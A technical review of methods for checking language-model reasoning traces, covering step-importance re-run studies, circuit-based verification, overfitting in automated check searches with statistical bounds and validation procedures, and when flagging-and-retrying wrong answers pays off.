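Graders that learn from re-runs depend on the assumption that a step's text reveals how the step changes the chance of success. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related one in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems, then restarted the model 50 times from each step. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its original final answer. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that the change exceeded 10 percentage points.

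One geometry trace contains two similar remarks. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error setting up the problem, and nothing changes. In the second, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This leads it to find a wrong sign, and the probability of reaching its final answer rises from about 52% to 94%. A person reading the two remarks would have little reason to expect such different effects.

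Du and colleagues then asked language models to rate the importance of each step from the text, and also trained critics to predict it. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about 0.02 because only about 2% of steps were consequential. The importance labels were only estimates from 50 restarts, so a perfect score was unattainable. To find a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they used half of the restarts to predict the labels from the other half.

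| | Traces with incorrect answers | Traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The more capable untrained judges beat random guessing, but even the best scored only between a ninth and a sixth of the ceiling. Training helped a lot on incorrect traces, though Du and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may reflect an easy task, because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer. On correct traces, the trained critics remained far below the ceiling, and larger critics did little better than small ones.

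A step's importance is different from its correctness. A false step may change nothing because the model was going to give the same answer anyway, and a necessary step may have no measured importance because the model would nearly always have produced it. So these results don't show that judges are bad at finding errors, but they are evidence against labels from re-runs, which measure the same kind of quantity as importance. When Du and colleagues used the probability of a correct answer instead of the probability of the original answer, the judges and critics did worse.

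The restarts also showed how often the outcome was settled early. The smallest model was likely to end correctly from the first step onwards in 24% of responses with its longer "thinking" mode off, and in 61% with it on. This may help explain how Chi's text features could predict correctness in maths after only a tenth of the trace.

### Scoring the structure of the argument

*TRACE* (May 2026) instead scores how well the steps fit together as an argument. Such a score is often too high for fluent reasoning from a false premise. In the duck-egg trace, for example, every line after the false premise that Janet has 48 eggs follows from the one before, so the structure looks sound.

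The opposite mistake, giving a low score to a hesitant but correct trace, could be just as serious with recent reasoning models, because they often stop to recheck their work. A structure score might still help find unsupported conclusions, but another method would have to check the premises.

### Looking inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, for example to predict whether the current step is wrong. It takes little compute, but when it flags a step, a person learns only that the activations resemble those from earlier mistakes.

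In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) try to capture more of the model's computation with Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a four-stage method they apply to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

1. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to give the same output using features that a person can more easily interpret. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
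2. At the end of each reasoning step, they build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input words, the active features and the possible next words, and its edges show how strongly one node influenced another.
3. They keep the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output, then describe the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their strength, the density of connections and the uncertainty of the next word.
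4. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

CRV was tested on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. The table gives CRV's AUROC and the best AUROC from each group of baselines.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the model's output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
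| Scores from how activations change across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Trained probes on activations | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| *Share of steps that are wrong* | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

CRV beats the other methods in every comparison, but wrong steps are so rare that most of its flags would be false alarms at high recall. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it has to flag 79.6% of the correct ones. About 8% of its flags would then be right, barely above the 6.6% from flagging steps at random. On arithmetic, 3% would be right at the same recall.

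The probes are also suspiciously weak. On two of the three datasets, the best layer for them was layer 0, which represents only the individual words, before the model has processed them. Averaged over a step, that representation is close to a count of how often each word appears. Perhaps the deeper layers contain little that a simple probe can use, or these probes were poor. Zhao and colleagues can't claim much for CRV over activation-based methods in general until they have tested it against a better probe.

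Another of their experiments raises doubts about what CRV detects. They built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. At least for word problems, then, the signal may reflect how likely the model is to fail at that point rather than the failure itself.

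The shape of the graph doesn't add much either. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics on its connections and paths lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, compared with 4.2 points for leaving out those on the activity and influence of its nodes.

The GSM8K labels also call for some caution, because another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned them. On about 700 steps from the two synthetic datasets, Llama agreed with people 84.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 between two people. The synthetic labels are probably more accurate, because Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which Llama and a program agreed.

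### Transfer to other kinds of problem

CRV depends heavily on having seen the right kind of mistake. This table gives AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

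A classifier trained on arithmetic does worse on GSM8K word problems than a simple score computed from the model's output, even though those problems are full of arithmetic. Training on all the tasks restores most of the performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways internally. That could be right, but the classifier may also have learned what graphs look like for particular expressions or formats, which would produce the same results.

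### Changing a feature to correct a mistake

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair errors that CRV had flagged. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. They traced the flag to a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147.

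In a second case, the model turned −(5 + (4 × 9)) into −1 − 41 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to compute −1 × 41, which gives the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory, but they take these repairs as evidence that the patterns CRV detects help cause the errors. I think that goes too far, because turning off a multiplication feature should make a model less likely to multiply whether or not the pattern in the graph contributed to the mistake. There were also only two cases, and a person chose the feature in each. To support the causal claim, they could apply the same procedure to a few hundred flagged steps, change randomly chosen features for comparison, and count how many correct steps the changes spoil.

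### Accuracy, access, cost and reasons

The ProcessBench scores and AUROCs below come from different data and measure different things, so they don't give a ranking.

| Method | Accuracy | Access needed | Cost | What a person sees when a step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic check | Missed the two-thirds of LLaMA-2's wrong traces that had no false equation | Trace | Almost nothing | The false equation |
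| Grader that outputs scores | 31.5 to 65.8 on ProcessBench | Question and trace | One pass through a small or medium model | A number |
| Grader that writes an analysis | 74.3 to 75.8 for GPRM | Question and complete trace | A written analysis for each step | Reasons, which may not explain the verdict |
| Language-model judge | 61.9 for GPT-4o, 87.9 for o1-mini | Question and trace | A call to a large model | Reasons, which may not explain the verdict |
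| Probe on activations | AUROC 0.54 to 0.56 in Zhao and colleagues' tests | The model's internals | Very little once trained | A number |
| CRV | AUROC 0.70 to 0.92 | The model's weights and trained transcoders | A graph for each step | Graph statistics, which an expert can sometimes trace to a feature |

CRV takes too much computation for everyday use. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on data from 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 H200 graphics processors, and say the whole process needs orders of magnitude more resources than the other methods. They present CRV as a scientific instrument. Outsiders also can't use CRV on a closed model, but they can use a step grader or judge with any provider that shows the trace.

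When only the text is available, a strong language-model judge is the baseline other checks need to beat. Its written reasons help a person find and directly check the suspected error, even if those reasons didn't produce the verdict. An arithmetic check still has the advantage of giving an exact reason with almost no compute. It could run before the judge and settle the easy cases.

None of these studies shows whether a readable check adds anything to a good judge. A simple test would be to run both on the same traces and count the incorrect traces that only the readable check flags, as well as the correct traces it flags by mistake.

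## Overfitting to small labelled sets, and how to prevent it

Comparing a readable check with a judge means little if the auditor built the check from the traces used for the comparison. A check overfits when it matches chance patterns in the labelled examples that won't recur in new ones. The auditor may not notice, because an overfitted check can score as well on the labelled examples as one that also works on new ones. Overfitting can happen because the auditor picked the best of many checks, because the check used information that won't be available in use, or because the examples were less independent than their number suggests.

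### Picking the winner on the same labels

AutoPyVerifier searches for sets of Python checks over 20 rounds, writing up to three revised sets in each. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the search with 27 settings (three values for each of three weights) and reported the best setting for each model and benchmark. They therefore compared up to 27 × 20 × 3 = 1,620 revised sets on the same labels, not counting the starting sets.

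The paper doesn't mention holding back any problems for a final test. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the 60 outputs cover 2024 and 2025, so none from those years were left to hold back. The transfer test used another model's answers, but to the same problems.

Suppose all 1,620 sets were worthless, and each of their verdicts was a coin toss. A single set would be right on about 30 of the 60 outputs, with about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting 43 or more right. But the best of 1,620 independent sets would get about 43 right on average. An auditor who looked only at that set would report an accuracy of 72%, when its true accuracy is 50%. The effect is smaller on the benchmarks with more outputs.

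| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | Right answers from the luckiest of 1,620 coins |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 43 (72%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 182 | 114 (63%) |
| ComplexFuncBench | 240 | 146 (61%) |
| IFBench | 300 | 179 (60%) |

If the published scores are macro-F1, as their pattern suggests, GPT-5.4's 80.1 on AIME corresponds to about 49 correct verdicts. The luckiest of 1,620 coins would match that in only about one search in 1,600, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation. GPT-5.4 mini's 73.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5's 73.1 correspond to about 45 correct verdicts, which the luckiest coin would match about one time in ten. The two Gemini models scored 62.5 and 51.5, well below the luckiest coin's 70 or so. Their searches can't have tried close to 1,620 independent sets, and most revisions probably gave much the same verdicts as the sets they came from.

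How much selection inflated the 80.1 depends on how many effectively independent sets the winner was chosen from. With 1,620 independent sets, each with a true accuracy of 61%, the best would typically get 49 right. With 60, each would need a true accuracy of about 68% for the best to do as well. If the winner had no close rivals, its true accuracy could be near the observed 82%. I suspect it's towards the top of that range, because its main rule compares the output's answer with one that GPT-5.4 probably worked out itself, and that should carry over to new problems. I expect a bigger drop for the sets that scored 73 or 74.

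Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also fitted a regression to see how the three weights affected the final score. The effects differed between benchmarks and models, and they take this as support for tuning the weights to each task. But some of those differences may be due to chance, and tuning the weights to those would overfit the labels.

### A limit on how far luck can go

A standard bound puts a ceiling on this kind of luck. Wassily Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963), considered averages of independent quantities. For one check fixed in advance and n independent examples, his inequality implies that the observed accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With M checks, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M times that. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε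 gives

ε = √(ln(2M ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

For 1,620 checks and 60 examples, the margin between observed and true accuracy is √(11.08 ÷ 120), or 0.30. So even if all 1,620 had existed before anyone saw the labels, an observed accuracy of 82% would guarantee a true accuracy of only 52%, which is lower than the 63% achieved by rejecting every AIME output.

| Checks compared | Largest gap with 60 examples (95% confidence) | Examples needed for a gap of 0.05 |
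|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 740 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 1,560 |
| 1,620 | 0.30 | 2,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 3,500 |

The number of checks enters through a logarithm, so trying a thousand times as many costs less than one might fear. The small number of examples does more of the damage. (The bound is for accuracy. F1 needs a different calculation.)

The bound still holds when the checks are dependent, because the sum of their individual chances of error is an upper limit whether or not they fail together. But dependence makes the bound too loose. If the 1,620 sets were all copies of one set, the right figure would be 0.18. If they behaved like 60 different sets, it would be 0.25, and the luckiest coin would get about 39 right instead of 43.

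A more serious problem is that the checks depend on the labels. The bound assumes that the auditor lists the checks before seeing the examples, but AutoPyVerifier's language model writes each revision after being given up to ten of the current set's mistakes in each direction. Once a set of checks makes only 11 mistakes on the 60 AIME outputs, the model is probably given all of them. The M in the formula should then count every set of checks the model might have written under different labels, and nobody knows that number.

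Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis handled infinite collections of rules in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) by counting the different patterns of verdicts the rules could produce on a sample. Their count doesn't help here, because unrestricted Python can produce all 2⁶⁰ possible patterns on 60 different outputs.

### Information the check won't have in use

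Hegde lists the mistakes found while building the arithmetic detector described earlier and how they affected the results. Few papers do this, and the list illustrates how leakage happens in practice.

The largest leak was a feature that counted the annotated steps in GSM8K's reference solution. Questions with longer solutions are probably harder, so the count helped predict which answers were wrong, and it raised AUROC from 0.717 to 0.791. A detector in use has no reference solution, so Hegde removed the feature and added a test to the code that rejects others like it.

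Another leak came from the way the data was split. Hegde cross-validated on the 2,568 training traces, which could include both a first attempt and a retry at the same question. A random split could put one attempt in training and the other in testing, so the classifier could recognise the question by its words without learning anything about the trace. When Hegde kept all attempts at a question on the same side of the split, accuracy at naming the type of failure fell from 65.7% to 61.3%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers barely changed (0.752 before, 0.753 after). Hegde had to rerun both evaluations to find out which result the faulty split had inflated.

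Hegde also chose the weight for combining the detector with the changed-question probe by looking at the test results. The best weight gave an AUROC of 0.778, and equal weights gave 0.773. This choice did little harm, since every weight from 0.1 to 0.9 gave an AUROC between 0.769 and 0.778. These corrections come from different versions of the system, so their effects can't be added together.

A different mistake was to count a question as solved if either the first attempt or the retry was right. A deployed system would have to pick one of the two, and picking the right one every time requires already knowing the correct answer.

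The corrected detector's drop from 0.781 in cross-validation to 0.741 on the test questions is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't all due to chance. The training and test traces may also have differed, because the pool of worked examples shown to the model grew during the training run but was fixed for the test.

Tests such as FORCE and REMOVE, which replace or delete the final answer, can expose a check that relies on that answer, but they wouldn't expose a feature taken from the reference solution. A simple precaution is to compute features in a separate program that receives only the question and the trace and can't open the answer file. This would also show where AutoPyVerifier's "reference_answer" came from.

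### Sixty traces from twelve questions

Repeated attempts at the same question increase the sampling error of a single check's score and make it much more likely that a check will score best by luck. Suppose that, in the earlier case of five attempts at each of twelve questions, the attempts at a question are either all right or all wrong. A check that depends only on the question, such as whether it mentions a triangle, gives all five attempts the same verdict, so its score rests on 12 independent results rather than 60.

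Flipping a coin once for each of the 12 questions gives all the right answers about once in 4,096 tries. The best of 1,620 checks that guess this way will almost always get at least 11 questions right, which is 55 of the 60 traces, and has about a one in three chance of getting all 60. Splitting the traces at random wouldn't reveal the problem, because most questions would have traces on both sides of the split and the worthless check would score just as well in testing.

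Different questions can also be related. Problems made from one template share wording and mistakes, as do questions about the same short story or piece of software. The auditor should therefore split the data by the largest unit that will be new when the check is used. If the check will face new kinds of problem, each kind should be entirely on one side of the split. AutoPyVerifier's AIME data has one output per problem, so it at least avoids repeated attempts at the same problem.

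### Readable rules can fit accidents

A rule can overfit even if it is simple enough for a person to read. One of AutoPyVerifier's starting sets for LiveCodeBench includes a rule that, for large problems, rejects any program containing the text `for last_diff in dp[j]`. That line uses a variable name chosen for one particular problem, and the model almost certainly took it from a labelled example in its prompt. The instructions forbid hard-coding the labels, but a rule that fits only one output has much the same effect. The search later dropped this rule.

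A person reading the code would spot that line at once, but thresholds are harder to judge. The best AIME set has limits of 12 uses of "try" and five of "already tried", and it compares the last six stated answers. Nothing about mathematics makes 12 a better limit than 10 or 15. If each of these three numbers could take 20 values, the same code could express 8,000 different rules. The model doesn't have to try them all, because it can pick the numbers from the examples.

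### When a few labels are enough

Having few labels doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked language models to work out hidden rules from 200 labelled examples. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample.) In most tasks the input was a string of 100 bits or digits. The rule might be whether three particular bits add up to an odd number, whether the string is a palindrome, or whether the number is prime.

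The researchers gave the model 100 of the examples, and it wrote up to five Python programs. They ran these on the other 100 examples and kept the program with the fewest errors. They never showed the model these results. A final test used 10,000 new cases.

GPT-5-Thinking, with tools for running code, found programs that scored 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks. Random forests and small fine-tuned language models mostly scored near 50%. A small network trained on 100,000 examples of one task, the parity of ten hidden bits, fitted all of them but got about half of the new cases wrong. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100% on only one task, so the method depends heavily on the model that writes the programs.

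The procedure also limits how much luck can inflate the auditor's score. The best of five worthless programs would be expected to get about 56 of the 100 selection examples right, which is 6 points above chance, compared with 22 points for the best of 1,620 coins on 60 examples. The final test removes this inflation. On a task based on SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input, the chosen program got 50.1% on the final test.

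#### Counting short programs

The theory behind this goes back at least to *Occam's Razor* (1987), by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. There are few short rules, so a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by accident. In the version that Singhal and colleagues use, a program of L characters, drawn from an alphabet of A characters, fits all m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is then at most

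[L × ln A + ln(2L² ÷ δ)] ÷ m

With 128 possible characters and δ at 5%, a 100-character program needs about 10,000 examples to bring the bound on its error rate down to 5%. With 60 examples, the formula gives no guarantee for a program longer than ten characters. AutoPyVerifier's sets of checks run to dozens of lines and don't fit all their examples.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every string of characters as equally likely, whereas a language model gives more probability to rules built on familiar ideas, such as palindromes and primes. David McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) allows for such prior knowledge. In bounds of this kind, ln(1 ÷ P) can replace L × ln A, where P is the probability the auditor assigned to the rule before seeing any labels. For a rule with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, this term is 6.9, compared with 485 for an arbitrary 100-character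 program.

An auditor could have a model write 20 checks from the task description alone, then use the labels only to choose among them. With 60 labels, the Hoeffding bound for 20 checks is 0.24. That is still wide, but it is a valid guarantee, unlike the 0.30 for a search that uses the labels as it goes.

#### Why reasoning is a harder case

The hidden-rule tasks have an exact answer and no wrong labels. The correct program gets all 100 selection examples right, and random guessing would do so with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the two are easy to tell apart. The validity of a reasoning trace, however, probably has no short, exact rule in terms of words and equations, and the labels contain errors. A useful check with a true accuracy of 65% would get 39 of 60 examples right on average, and would usually score lower than the best of 1,620 checks that guess at random.

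The method also depends on how familiar the task is to the model. When Singhal and colleagues added 47 to each number before testing whether it was prime, accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. They also tried the method on five sets of ordinary data, such as census records used to predict income, and rescaled the inputs so that the model couldn't easily recognise them. These datasets are probably more like reasoning traces, because no exact rule is known for them. The programs beat the standard methods on one of the five and came within two points of the best on the others. These results are respectable but much weaker than those on palindromes and primes.

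Human judgements can be harder still to learn from a small sample. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a language-model judge would agree with a person about which of two answers was better. They studied preferences rather than whether reasoning was correct, but an auditor faces a similar problem. GPT-5.4, as the judge, agreed with people on 63.9% of 2,949 coding comparisons. The team then trained four standard classifiers on 590 human labels each and used them to correct the judge, but agreement fell to between 59.5% and 63.2%.

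AURA, the paper's own method, spreads each label to similar comparisons and asks people to label those where another label seems most useful. It reached 67.2% with about 101 labels, a gain of about 97 comparisons. Part of that gain may just be the labels themselves, because the score seems to include the comparisons that people labelled. (The starting accuracy in the paper's simulation adds up only if the labelled starting examples are included.) The same effect can't explain the result for a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where about 279 labels raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% on 8,884 comparisons, a gain of about 2,130 comparisons.

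The method relies on the assumption that similar comparisons deserve similar labels. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the step that spreads labels, agreement for another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 66.9% to 53.4%, below its starting point of 63.6%. With few labels, any method must get most of its information from assumptions, and a wrong assumption can leave the auditor worse off.

### Grouped and nested splits

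The most direct remedy is to test the whole search on questions held out from it. Nested cross-validation does this while leaving most of the labels available for the search.

1. Divide the questions into five groups, keeping all traces of a question together.
2. Set one group aside and run the whole search on the other four. This includes choosing weights, thresholds and the aggregation rule, with further splits inside the four groups where needed.
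3. Score the winning checks once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other groups and combine the results.

Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon measured what happens without the outer split in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2006). They generated data with no difference between the two classes, so the true error rate was 50%, then tuned classifiers to minimise the cross-validated error. That error fell below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and on 38% for another. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to 50%.

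Using five outer groups with AutoPyVerifier would require at least 135 searches instead of 27. The result would describe the search procedure, since each round may return a different set of checks. It would estimate the right quantity, but with only 60 problems and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way.

### A test set used once

A separate test set can support a claim about one particular set of checks. The auditor first freezes everything that affects a verdict: the code, thresholds, aggregation rule, and the model and prompt that fill in any fields. The auditor then runs the checks once on the test traces and reports the result, whatever it is. Ren and colleagues tested their judging prompt this way.

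Freezing one set of checks in advance also reduces the number of labels needed. If the set's accuracy is about 70%, measuring it to within 5 points takes roughly 320 independent labelled examples by the usual normal approximation, or 740 by Hoeffding's more cautious bound. Choosing among 1,620 sets on the same data takes about 2,200 for a comparable guarantee.

It is hard to stop tuning after a disappointing test result, but if the auditor then changes a threshold, the test set has become part of the development set. To report honestly, the auditor would then either state how many times they used the test set or label a new one.

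### Rerunning the search on shuffled labels

A permutation test shows how well the auditor's search does when there is nothing to find. The auditor shuffles the labels, so that any link between traces and labels is accidental, then reruns the entire search, records the best check's score, and repeats the process many times. Markus Ojala and Gemma Garriga describe tests of this kind in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010).

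The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real one) ÷ (1 + the number of shuffled runs), so nineteen shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.05. For AutoPyVerifier, that would take 19 × 27 = 513 extra searches, which is a lot of compute, though the auditor could drop the 27 settings and fix the weights in advance. Shuffling only the final set's labels would take much less compute, but it wouldn't account for how the search found that set.

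The test automatically accounts for dependence between the checks, because searches on shuffled labels produce the same kind of near-duplicate checks as the real search. But to test whether a check distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, the auditor should shuffle labels only among attempts at that question. Otherwise, a check that only detects hard questions would pass.

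Passing the shuffled-label test shows only that the search can find some connection between the traces and the labels, not how accurate the checks will be on new questions. A language model may also behave differently when the labels make no sense, for instance by ignoring them, so the scores on shuffled labels aren't a good measure of how much the real score is inflated.

### The reusable holdout

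Auditors rarely use a test set, or holdout, just once. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use one repeatedly without overfitting to it. The auditor never sees the holdout examples and gets each score from a program, which compares the check's accuracy on the development set with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering after a set number of large differences.

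In their demonstration, the features were unrelated to the labels, and an analyst repeatedly used the holdout to choose among them. The resulting classifier was no better than chance, but its measured accuracy was about 63% with an ordinary holdout. With the reusable holdout, it was about 50%.

This would suit an automated search well, since the program could answer requests from a language model as easily as from a person. But the demonstration had 10,000 examples in each half and a threshold of 0.04. With 60 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 0.065, above that threshold, so the program would be reacting mostly to chance. AutoPyVerifier's critic would also have to stop receiving individual mistakes from the holdout, because the protection covers only scores.

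### Collecting evidence in stages

An auditor who can obtain new labels in batches may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because checking after every batch makes it more likely that one will be low by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values, which allow early stopping. It introduces POPPER, a system in which language models design and run statistical tests of scientific hypotheses.

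An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is nothing to find, like the payout on a fair 1 euro bet. Jean Ville published a proof in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. So the auditor can multiply the e-values from successive batches and stop when the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false discovery.

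POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value using a formula from Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang's *E-values* (2021), κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting κ to one half gives 1 ÷ (2√p), which matches POPPER's published example. In that example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a molecule that immune cells use for signalling.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
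|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins interact physically? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the genes' activity levels rise and fall together? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants affecting ZAP70 also affect the pathway? | no result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

POPPER allows a 10% false-positive rate, so its threshold is 10 and the last test decides the outcome. The published total implies that the test without a result was assigned a p-value of 1.

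Huang and colleagues tested the error control by scrambling columns of the data so that the hypotheses were false. They ran POPPER on one broad benchmark and two biological ones.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
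| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

In the relevance check, another language model judges whether each proposed test bears on the hypothesis. Without this check, an unrelated finding can count as support. Model quality also matters. POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid, and a weak model can get both wrong.

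These experiments didn't involve judging reasoning traces, but the method could transfer. The auditor would freeze a check, test it on a new batch of labelled questions, and convert the p-value for "no better than chance" into an e-value. Four batches with p-values of 0.2, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 would give e-values whose product is 25.5, above the threshold of 20. The auditor could even revise the check between batches, using only the earlier ones, but the product would then show only that at least one version beat chance, not which one. Every batch has to be new, so e-values don't help an auditor who has 60 labels and can't get more.

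### New questions as well as new models

Testing a check on a new model's output shows whether it relies on patterns specific to the original model, such as how answers are introduced, while testing it on new questions shows whether it relies on incidental features of the original ones. AutoPyVerifier's transfer test changes only the model. An auditor who wants to claim that a check generalizes to both new models and new questions should report four results, for the original model and a new one, each on the original questions and on new ones. If performance drops only when the model changes, or only when the questions change, the auditor can tell which of the two the check had overfitted to.

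Additional AIME questions are easy to find. The pre-2024 papers contain hundreds of problems, but models may have memorised the answers, which could make their outputs less typical. The 2026 papers would mostly avoid memorisation, but they add only 30 problems, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 30 outputs is uncertain by about 16 points either way. Combining several recent competitions would give a more useful test than searching again on the original 60 problems.

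## What happens when a flag triggers an action

Even a check that separates wrong traces from correct ones can be useless, because its value depends on what someone does with a flag. Hegde tried the most common response, asking the model again. The arithmetic detector flagged 540 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with 87.6% precision, and LLaMA-2-7B-chat made a second attempt at each. Replacing the flagged answers with the new ones raised the number of correct answers from 367 to 375.

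### When a retry pays

A retry can repair a wrong answer or damage a correct one. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs and D the share of flagged correct answers that it damages. If the detector flags N answers with precision π, then πN of them are wrong and (1 − π)N are correct, so the number of correct answers changes by

N × [π × R − (1 − π) × D]

This is positive only if

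π > D ÷ (R + D)

On the test questions, the detector flagged 473 wrong answers and 67 correct ones. Retrying corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 correct answers wrong (D = 74.6%). The break-even precision was therefore 85.9%, and the detector's precision was 1.7 points higher. The net gain of 8 questions is not statistically significant (p = 0.50).

First attempts were right on 67 of the 540 flagged questions, and retries were right on 75. A detector that mostly recognises hard questions would produce a result like this. Suppose a check flags every attempt at questions that a model gets right 20% of the time. Of 100 flagged answers, 80 are wrong, so precision is 80%. Plain retries are also right 20% of the time, so they fix 16 of the 80 wrong answers and turn 16 of the 20 correct ones wrong. The net gain is zero, which makes 80% the break-even precision.

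For plain retries, then, within-problem AUROC matters more than the pooled figure. A check has to pick out the worse attempts at a question, because knowing that the question is hard gains nothing. (Hegde's retries weren't quite plain, since a diagnosis of the first failure helped to choose the worked examples shown to the model.)

The choice of threshold also depends on the repair rate (R) and the damage rate (D). Hegde set the threshold using 1,500 training questions and the rates from the training run, where R was 16.1% and D was 76.5%.

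| Share of answers flagged | Precision | Expected net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | +20 |
| 20% | 95.7% | +36 |
| 40% | 90.7% | +45 |
| 50% | 88.0% | +37 |
| 70% | 82.1% | −5 |
| 100% | 71.2% | −159 |

The most precise setting leaves too many wrong answers alone to be the best choice. Hegde chose 40%, which should have added about 39 correct answers on a test set of 1,319 questions, but the result fell short. Lower precision on the test questions accounts for a little under half of the shortfall, and a lower repair rate accounts for most of the rest. In training, the diagnosis came straight from Hegde's rules, but on the test questions it came from a classifier that matched those rules only 59% of the time.

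Retrying the questions chosen by the detector added 4.8 points on the 400 development questions and 0.6 points on the test set. Retrying the same number of randomly chosen development questions lowered the score by 2.7 points. Hegde treats the development result as supporting evidence only, because the same questions had informed the calibration.

Hegde also tried using the changed-question probe to choose between the first answer and the retry. That gave 382 correct answers, the most of any policy, but the gain of 15 wasn't significant (p = 0.091), even before correcting for picking the best of five policies. The probe decided only 90 of the 1,319 questions. Using it to cancel unnecessary retries helped even less, because it cancelled the retry for only 3 of the 67 correct answers that the detector had flagged.

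### Better detection or better repair

The same formula gives a rough idea of what an improvement would be worth.

| Change, with 540 flags unless stated | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Retries never damage a correct answer | 58 |
| Perfect detector | 66 |
| Repair rate doubled | 66 |
| Perfect detector that flags all 952 wrong answers | 117 |
| Repair rate of 50% | 187 |

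These estimates assume that retries would repair newly flagged answers at the same rate as before. That may be wrong, because a perfect detector would also flag the misread questions and wrong plans that the current one misses.

Hegde concludes that repair is the main obstacle, because precision can rise by at most 12.4 points, which would gain 58 questions, while a perfect repair rate would gain about 415. But the second figure assumes a model that solves every flagged question it has just failed, which is not a realistic case to design a detector for. Small improvements in precision and repair matter equally, since one extra point of either gains about 4.7 questions.

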